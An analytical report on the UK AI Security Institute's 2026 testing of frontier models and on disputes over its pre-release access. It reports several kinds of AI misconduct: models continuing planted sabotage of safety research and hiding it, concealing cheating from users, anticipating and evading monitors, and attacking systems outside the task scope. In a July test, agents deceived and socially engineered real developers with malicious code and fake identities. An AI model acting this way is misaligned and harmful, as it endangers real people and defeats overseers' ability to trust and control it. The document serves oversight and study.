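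Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The model then appears unable to do a task it had just not finished. AISI found that about 8 per cent of its short hacking tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens, and that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so a low cap hides some of the progress between them. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimate of the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder gives the corresponding doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own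 work, as it can by running code.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting a model's ability as a curve across token budgets, with the test conditions stated. OpenAI did this for many of its own tests of GPT-5.6, but it published AISI's scores without the token budget used. Following the recommendation also makes pre-release testing more demanding. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". These evaluations are also slow, so a company that gives AISI a model shortly before launch may receive a score that understates the model's ability.

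### Would the new models sabotage safety research?

AISI repeated its two sabotage tests from the spring: the unprompted test, and the continuation test, in which sabotage has already begun.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Began sabotage unprompted | No confirmed cases | No cases |
| Refused to help with safety research | Never | Never fully; partly in 7.2% of cases |
| Continued existing sabotage | About 1% | 14% |
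| Hid it from the user, among cases where it continued | 76% | 69% |
| Mentioned being tested, unprompted test | 3.2% | 0% |
| Mentioned being tested, continuation test | 9% | 1.3% |

The 76 per cent is a share of very few cases. Sol both continued the sabotage and hid it in fewer than one run in a hundred. The 69 per cent for Mythos 5 covers only cases where the record AISI planted included written reasoning.

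Mythos 5's rate of 14 per cent is the most worrying result in the table. In the same round of tests, the rate was 2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 1 per cent for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. AISI had measured 7 per cent for Mythos Preview in April, before it reran the test on the version Anthropic released. The drop from 7 to 2 per cent suggests that rates can be reliably compared only within a single round, which is also a reason not to use the table to rank Sol against Mythos 5.

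AISI was unsure how much the 14 per cent meant for real use, where a model may never encounter sabotage already in progress, but it gave several reasons to take the result seriously. A model might take a small harmful step because it misunderstood the user, then continue even after the user's wishes became clear. One misbehaving copy of a model might lead other copies to continue its work. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in situations AISI had not tested.

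In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. It based this on its own automated assessment, which covers a much wider range of behaviour than AISI's test, so the statement can be true despite AISI's result. The announcement did not include AISI's finding of a 14-fold difference between the two models on one kind of misconduct, but Anthropic published it in full in the system card.

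AISI used new methods to make its scenarios for Mythos 5 more realistic, and it credited them for how rarely the model mentioned being tested. The methods depended on non-public access to the probabilities the model gave to certain tokens in its output. Neither company had listed this access among the things it gave AISI in 2025. Yet when AISI showed Mythos 5 pairs of real and imitation records, the model correctly identified the real one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Mythos Preview. As in the spring, a model could have noticed that it was being tested without mentioning it.

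### Why the reasoning matters

When a model reports an impossibly good result on a research task, a tester may be unable to tell from its code and final message whether the result is an honest mistake or a deliberate deception. The chain of thought can settle the question if the model wrote there that it was cheating.

AISI tested Sol on ImpossibleMLEBench, a test it had built in which a model has to reach unattainable scores on machine-learning tasks. In its reasoning, Sol sometimes described its own strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out when it summarised its work for the user. In some cases it also seemed to anticipate how it might be monitored, and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected.

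AISI found the same pattern in ControlArena, which tests whether a model can secretly do something unwanted while completing a legitimate task. Monitors given only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors also given its reasoning, and access to the raw reasoning helped especially. A business that runs Sol and sees only its actions and messages is therefore less able to detect such behaviour than one that can also see its reasoning.

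The reasoning is useful only as long as a model writes its real intentions there. AISI found that Sol could control its chain of thought to some extent, but not enough to invalidate this kind of monitoring. Sol also could not yet reliably sustain a hidden strategy without detection. AISI then tested how much Sol could work out without writing anything down. On mathematics problems its time horizon was 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 for GPT-5.5 but below the trend that the research group Redwood Research had estimated for the best public models. AISI considered the below-trend result favourable, because reasoning that a model does not write down is harder to monitor.

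AISI saw more of Sol's reasoning than it had of earlier models', which makes the results harder to compare. It could not see all the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it may have missed deception that it would have caught in Sol. OpenAI warned readers about this. A rise in detected deception from one model to the next could mean that the newer model deceives more, or only that testers could see more of its reasoning.

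### Cheating in five models

Later in July, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its own hacking tests. The study defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the scope of the task or against its rules. The models were supposed to hack only the target they were given. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked other systems, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

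AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and checked it against examples that people had identified. It treats the resulting rates as minimums. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives them for 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
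| Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

In the AISI results given in OpenAI's system card, Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15 per cent. In the later study, Sol cheated about one percentage point more often than GPT-5.5, a gap that could easily be chance with 475 runs each. Neither publication explains the discrepancy, and the safest conclusion is that AISI had not shown a clear difference between the two models. AISI also found no general tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thought that training methods had a large influence.

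When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They may sometimes have sincerely misunderstood the rules. Reading the chain of thought was not enough to detect cheating either, because the models often cheated without reasoning about it. In other cases, the chain of thought showed a model considering whether an action would be cheating before doing it anyway.

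When a configuration error made its task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI's account does not name the model, but OpenAI's system card describes a closely matching incident and identifies the model as GPT-5.6.

AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results. It warned that faster releases could leave testers too little time for this review.

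### Who decides what the public is told

Cheating did spoil one of the other outside evaluations of Sol. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it discarded them. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It judged from other evidence that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

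OpenAI had given METR the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the raw chain of thought. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications teams to review and approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 was subject to the same condition, and METR noted then that none of its other published reports were.

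Because METR could publish its own report, readers can compare it with OpenAI's summary in the system card. The summary includes the high rate of cheating and METR's doubts about its own figures. OpenAI suggests the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. The summary leaves out METR's observations that Sol also concealed misbehaviour and that the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed such incidents, and the summary leaves out this point in OpenAI's favour too.

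Readers cannot make the same check on AISI's tests of Sol's safeguards or on the sabotage results, because only OpenAI's paraphrase of them is public. The paraphrase is unflattering, since OpenAI reported the jailbreaks in every round, the concealed sabotage and AISI's expectation that more jailbreaks would follow. But readers cannot tell what OpenAI left out, or whether AISI would have stressed different points. Anthropic's practice of printing AISI's conclusions in AISI's words is better, although Anthropic still decided where they appeared and how to describe them in its summary.

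AISI has some freedom to publish. It wrote its own reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, and its cheating study includes unflattering results about both companies' models. It is unclear whether the companies had to approve these publications or could have blocked them. METR attached a note on its terms to its report, but AISI did not do so for either of its July studies. A similar note from AISI would reveal no secrets about any model, and would let readers judge whether a finding is missing from a system card because AISI never made it or because AISI could not publish it.

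## July to October 2026: AI agents act outside one of the institute's tests

In late July 2026, AISI was running a hacking test on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents turned from the simulated network they were supposed to attack to real people and organisations. When OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI models with protections switched off, the obvious dangers were theft and leaks, but this danger came from the models themselves.

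The two models responsible, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had already launched, so this was not pre-release testing. But the companies let AISI disable the models' hacking classifiers, which ordinary customers could not do.

### A comparison of two cyber ranges

In a routine exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. In the prompt, AISI identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what they were allowed to do on the internet.

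AISI had left internet access open on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explained that the agents needed to download tools and that a human attacker would be online too. AISI had disabled the classifiers to measure what the models could do when nothing blocked them. It described both choices as common practice among evaluators.

Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that sealed it off from AISI's other systems. That barrier held, and no agent tried to break through it. The agents reached outsiders through the connection AISI had given them.

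### What the agents did

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day it cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

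AISI then searched the records of all 122 runs, by machine and by hand, and counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test. The earliest happened on 25 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the activity came from one Mythos 5 agent. It had mistaken two unconnected software developers for targets in the exercise because of chance matches in keywords and internet addresses, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent hid malicious code in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. It then created fake identities, including one posing as an independent reviewer, to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change. It also sent messages and files meant to get people or their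 AI coding assistants to run harmful code. When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied it, claimed to have corrected an innocent mistake, and substituted a new version of the harmful code.

Sol's two actions were milder. It opened accounts with outside internet services, and it used one such service to expose a server to the public internet. The server carried attack code meant for software in the simulated range. The set-up did not work, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

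Sol had also used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. That agent was almost certainly Mythos 5, the only other model that acted out of scope. One Mythos 5 agent had posted its account details and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The runs were not independent, so nine in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way on a fresh task.

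AISI found no real-world harm from the agents' actions. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and notify the users they approached. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, not because a technical barrier stopped the agents. People outside the test still had to fend off the agents' attempts to deceive them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the actions as having "impacted real people and organizations".

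### Why the agents went so far

AISI named several contributing factors, beginning with the agents' persistence. The task was hard, and the agents kept looking for ways to complete it. Some of the ways they found involved deceiving people, although nobody had instructed them to. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also contributed by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents did the same when they had all the instructions they needed.

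Other factors concerned how AISI had set up and supervised the test. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it thought models trained to behave well did not need such instructions. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic only after the agent had begun its campaign. According to Out-Law, AISI's technical report also lists the disabled classifiers among the five possible factors.

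AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had good reason to revisit it sooner. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI published its study of cheating, in which models had attacked systems outside their task during AISI's own hacking tests. OpenAI disclosed a serious incident of its own the same day. Four days was little time to redesign an evaluation, but AISI must have known its own results before it published them.

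It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. In a chain-of-thought passage quoted by iTnews, the agent wrote that it seemed more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

To investigate this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 again often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

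AISI's sabotage tests had raised the concern that a model might behave well because it suspected a test. In July, agents behaved much worse while expressing the same suspicion, sincerely or not. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that treats real people as simulated is dangerous to them whether or not it believes they are. Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe in a separate assessment published on the same day, 23 October, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

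### The pause and the October changes

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most evaluation activity.

The first change was to internet access. AISI had promised in August to build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had in all its other evaluations, and to require a justification for any internet access. It also introduced live monitoring meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions. Finally, it reassessed how it designs tests. Evaluators should now assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit. They should limit in advance what it could do and check that the test's intended solution works. AISI (2026) wrote later that month that test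 environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

These changes addressed the causes AISI had identified, but AISI called the work a first phase, and some evaluations had not resumed.

The institute had also begun searching its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. By early August it had scanned around 40,000 transcripts, containing nearly four million messages. iTnews reported the size of this search but not its results. Even if the search found nothing, it could have missed incidents, as Anthropic's first search did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems, but missed a set of records containing a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the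 search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

AISI also intended to have METR review the incident independently, and in August the two were still working out the scope. METR does not appear to have published a review by October. The October studies came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the main model involved, so those two organisations were still the main sources on what had gone wrong.

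### Whether AISI was a safe place to send such models

Other organisations also lost control of tests that summer. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a sandbox, broken into another company's servers and stolen confidential information. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline tests to the internet. The security company Irregular made a similar mistake while testing OpenAI's models. Its fictional target happened to share a name with a real website, and a model broke into that website.

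Those incidents did more damage than AISI's because the models got into outsiders' systems. AISI discovered its incident within days, whereas Anthropic did not find the one from January until August. But Anthropic's and Irregular's tests were connected to the internet by mistake, while AISI had chosen to give its agents internet access without monitoring them live. AISI's incident was also the first time it had seen a model direct social engineering at real people.

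The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". This is a fair criticism of AISI's containment. A company that gives a tester a model without classifiers relies on the tester to supply other protections, and AISI did not supply enough for three days in July.

AISI's defence was that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before companies widely deploy more capable models. It stopped the agents quickly, and a week later it published an account that included its own mistakes. Customers using Sol or Fable 5 with the classifiers on would probably not have encountered anything similar. But AISI had set out to compare two cyber ranges, not to look for deception, which it learned of from a traffic alert. The evaluation was also less controlled than AISI suggested, since outsiders had to stop the attack.

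AISI has since studied this behaviour more safely, in simulations without real targets. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will use.) AISI might not have known to build such a test without the July incident.

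As AISI stressed, its test conditions did not reflect how the public uses these models. But the finding matters outside testing, because Anthropic's Glasswing partners also run Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers. They therefore have good reason to restrict and monitor what it does online.

The incident is a better reason to put conditions on deep access than to end it. An agent that needs to download tools does not need to open accounts or write to strangers. AISI could have tested the same models, with the same classifiers off, on a restricted connection. But a sealed test may not show what a model could do in the real world. In August, AI companies were debating whether to move some of their own cyber tests onto the live internet for this reason, according to Insurance Journal.

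In its response, OpenAI thanked AISI, said it looked forward to continuing their collaboration, and promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would cover isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. OpenAI also wanted clearer procedures for reporting incidents. AISI had told OpenAI about this incident on 3 August, six days after the alert. OpenAI did not say whether it had agreed to the open connection beforehand.

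No public evidence shows that the incident influenced later decisions about AISI's access. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. It reversed this in October, soon after AISI announced its security changes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the request as a way to let US agencies finish their own reviews first. The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international AI safety efforts.

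## September and October 2026: access is withheld and then restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let US agencies test new models before AISI did. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request.

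British officials confirmed parts of this on the record. The account of the American side comes almost entirely from unnamed sources, because the White House did not publish the request or its withdrawal, and neither company explained its decisions.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's system card, and differ only in their safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only through programmes for approved users. At launch these users were all American organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners.

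According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access, and that no company had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. The Next Web had not verified the report, but other evidence supports its main point. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Anthropic's system card lists Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan as the outside organisations that attacked Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards, but not AISI. In June, Anthropic had published AISI's findings on Fable 5.

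It is harder to confirm that this was the first such case. In 2024 MPs heard suggestions that AISI could not get access to some developers' unreleased models, and in January 2026 Narayan declined to tell Parliament which models AISI had received. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) makes the narrower and more plausible claim that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before.

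The reports did not establish whether AISI saw Fable 5.1 before launch. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so a test of Mythos 5.1 would also have measured the abilities underlying Fable 5.1, which anyone could buy. AISI could have bought Fable 5.1 itself, but it would have learned little about hacking, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers when the classifiers flag a hacking request. Anthropic therefore found Fable 5.1's hacking performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. In one of Gray Swan's tests on coding tasks, Opus 4.8 handled 95 per cent of the requests that got a valid response.

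A spokesperson for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, said that AISI had tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The spokesperson did not criticise Anthropic and listed it among the companies AISI was still working with. British officials were more worried in private, and told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

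### The request to let American agencies go first

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK*). The office had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June.

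An unnamed senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also pointed out that these were American companies, and said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The reasoning is presumably that early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws would let American agencies find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before anyone else could exploit them.

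The official's claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. The two are consistent if American agencies had finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it before launch. In that case, the policy had been in place for some time without preventing pre-release testing in Britain.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, since it had so far not given AISI Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. It is not known whether OpenAI held any model back. On 25 September a British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. The request is well supported because officials of both governments gave the same account, but its date and exact wording are not public.

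### When a delay amounts to a ban

Some press reports described the request in stronger terms. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that AISI would not get access to models the two companies had launched on 22 September, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) said that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing. Politico, however, reported that the White House had asked the companies to wait until US agencies finished their tests. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) also reported that sharing with partners would follow once American systems were secure.

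Only one of the September launches clearly bypassed AISI:

| Model | Launch | Did AISI test it first? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, approved US organisations | No | Financial Times report. AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access. |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September, public | Not disclosed | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September, public | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
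| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not disclosed | Kelly counted it as withheld, but Anthropic had not confirmed this. |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not disclosed | OpenAI had not confirmed whether it withheld them. |

A delay does AISI little harm if American agencies finish their tests a month before launch. If they finish on launch day, AISI cannot test the model before release, even though nobody has forbidden it to. None of the reports mentions a deadline for the American tests. In the summer, GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public release in only 13 days, whereas AISI's most thorough evaluations take several weeks.

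The delay mattered more for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic limited the model to American organisations. While that restriction lasted, AISI could not buy access after launch, so the delay left it with no access at all.

The request also had less legal force than the June export restrictions, since it carried no reported penalties. But Anthropic had seen in June how quickly the US government could take the company's best models off the market, so it had good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion.

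### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the administration. The Straits Times, which carried Reuters' summary, said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. According to Butcher, the Telegraph also reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, and that the change covered Google DeepMind. The September reports had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so either the original request was broader than reported or Google had held back as a precaution.

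Narayan confirmed the outcome publicly the next day. *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said the UK had worked closely with the US to "keep" its access. That word understates the interruption, since AISI's director had acknowledged missing a model. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg pressed him on whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

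None of these accounts mentions a written undertaking from the White House or the companies, and neither government is known to have published one. In June, by contrast, Lutnick had imposed and lifted the export controls by letter, so the companies had a text to refer to. The companies' 2025 memoranda with Britain do not promise access before release either. AISI's position in October therefore rested on a British minister's description of a decision that the American government could change again.

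Narayan also did not say whether American agencies would still go first, how long they could take, or whether AISI would now receive Mythos 5.1. Butcher reported that Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the amendments concerned how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches and would not require an AI company to show AISI a model.

### Why Anthropic held back

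Pressure from the US government is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's decision. An American official described the request, a British official confirmed it, and Anthropic wrote on the day of the launch that it was coordinating access with the US government. The request also fits what officials had done over the summer. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

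Butcher wrote that the White House gave its order in September, prompting Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September and must have planned the restriction earlier. Either the White House gave the order earlier than the press reports suggest, or Anthropic anticipated what officials wanted.

Anthropic may have complied so readily to protect its business. Another dispute with Washington like the one in June would probably have hurt it far more than disappointing the institute in London. The company never gave a reason, so this is an inference from its situation.

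It is less likely that Anthropic was avoiding AISI's scrutiny. AISI had embarrassed Anthropic in August by publishing an account of how Mythos 5 targeted real software developers, and The Next Web described the institute as one of the most direct critics of how AI agents behave. But one of OpenAI's models also misbehaved in that incident, and OpenAI still gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic itself also published many unflattering findings about Mythos 5.1, including that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

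### Why Washington wanted to go first

The White House's stated reason was security, which deserves to be taken seriously because Mythos 5.1 was very good at hacking. In one of Anthropic's tests, run without some of Firefox's usual defences, it turned known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. An agency that received such a model a few weeks early could fix many security flaws in that time.

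But this argument justifies withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI only if the model added much to what AISI already had. AISI had already run Mythos 5 with its hacking classifiers disabled, and that model succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts on the same Firefox test. On another Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 took full control of a program on 17 targets, up from 13, but was no better at finding flaws. Anthropic was also letting every Fable 5.1 customer search for vulnerabilities in source code. AISI already had a dangerous model, and Mythos 5.1 would have given it somewhat stronger attacks.

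Another security concern is that a foreign government might let a model leak. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had left his post as AISI's chief scientist by October, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from AISI removes one possible route for theft but leaves the more obvious ones open.

AISI's loss of control over agents in July would also have been an understandable reason to hesitate, but the American official did not mention it.

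The protectionist explanation is that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a national asset and sees little reason to share it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", according to The Next Web. He argued that officials in Washington could see a British-led network of safety institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thought it "unserious" for any British AI strategy to rely on AISI beyond the next two years.

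The European Union's treatment fits this view. On 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it had no access to Mythos 5.1, which Americans were using. The official's remark that "they're American companies" also sounds more like a claim of ownership than an argument about security.

The quick reversal is evidence against a settled protectionist policy. It also slightly weakens the security explanation, because the White House apparently gave up a general rule after lobbying, and no official announced that American systems were now secure. Most likely, officials wanted an American head start, partly for security and partly because they thought the United States was entitled to one, but not enough to prolong a dispute with a close ally. The Straits Times reported a wider change of approach in the same days. On 9 October, Trump's AI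 task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, although Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

The American lawyer Preston Byrne offered another explanation in a comment on X, that Britain lost access because of its regulation of online speech. Neither government has given this as a reason.

### What testing after release loses

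In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the purpose of working with developers was to find vulnerabilities and fix them "before they are widely used". If AISI had begun testing ChatGPT Agent only after its launch in 2025, customers could have been exposed to weaknesses that OpenAI instead patched before launch.

Late testing is still useful because the models run on the companies' own servers, so a company can strengthen a classifier at any time without asking customers to install anything. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June. But a serious finding leaves the company with a harder choice after launch, because it can no longer just delay the release, and withdrawing the product would disrupt customers who depend on it.

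The public also loses an independent opinion when a company decides that a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking. A model reaches the upper tier when it can run entire cyber operations by itself, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to this but had not yet shown any new offensive ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, did not believe this and thought the model probably belonged in the upper tier.

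AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end, which is part of what is in dispute. The hacking results in the system card come from four other tests, all of which concern finding or exploiting individual flaws. Anthropic developed two of them, one with the browser maker Mozilla, and the other two are public benchmarks. Mowshowitz considered the disagreement largely moot for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic was protecting it as though it were in the upper tier. The disagreement matters more for Mythos 5.1, whose users have looser safeguards.

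An outside test would also have helped in biology. Anthropic tested how the models handled long conversations in which a simulated user gradually worked towards a biological weapon. Without the extra safeguards that customers encounter, Fable 5.1 handled 73 per cent of the conversations appropriately, down from 94 per cent for Fable 5, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic wrote that its other layers of protection helped to make up for the decline. AISI was well placed to check that claim because it had spent much of 2025 attacking this kind of protection.

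American testers could do some of this work instead, but fewer specialists examine a model before launch if it goes only to CAISI, the smaller body. The Next Web reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

Britain also loses time to prepare its own defences. The White House wanted American systems secured before others had the new models, and British hospitals, banks and ministries have the same need. Narayan said in his October speech that two pilot projects had used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots, Stan reports. He also set up a task force to protect government systems. If AISI first sees a model after its release, it cannot warn the people repairing those systems in advance about what attackers may be able to do.

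## November and December 2026: testing after the reversal, and the case for a legal right of access

With its access restored, AISI tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. The model attacked Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI had built, and broke in on every attempt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and AISI published the results on 1 December.

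The arrangement behind this test was as fragile as it had been in September, because OpenAI could still refuse to give AISI the model and the White House could still ask OpenAI to refuse.

### Which models AISI tested before release

The evidence that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release is strong. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the dates of the test. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI confirmed to The Guardian that AISI had worked on a pre-deployment version. AISI also studied whether the model misbehaves on its own initiative, and OpenAI included that evaluation in the system card it published at launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the evaluation under the heading "Misaligned!".

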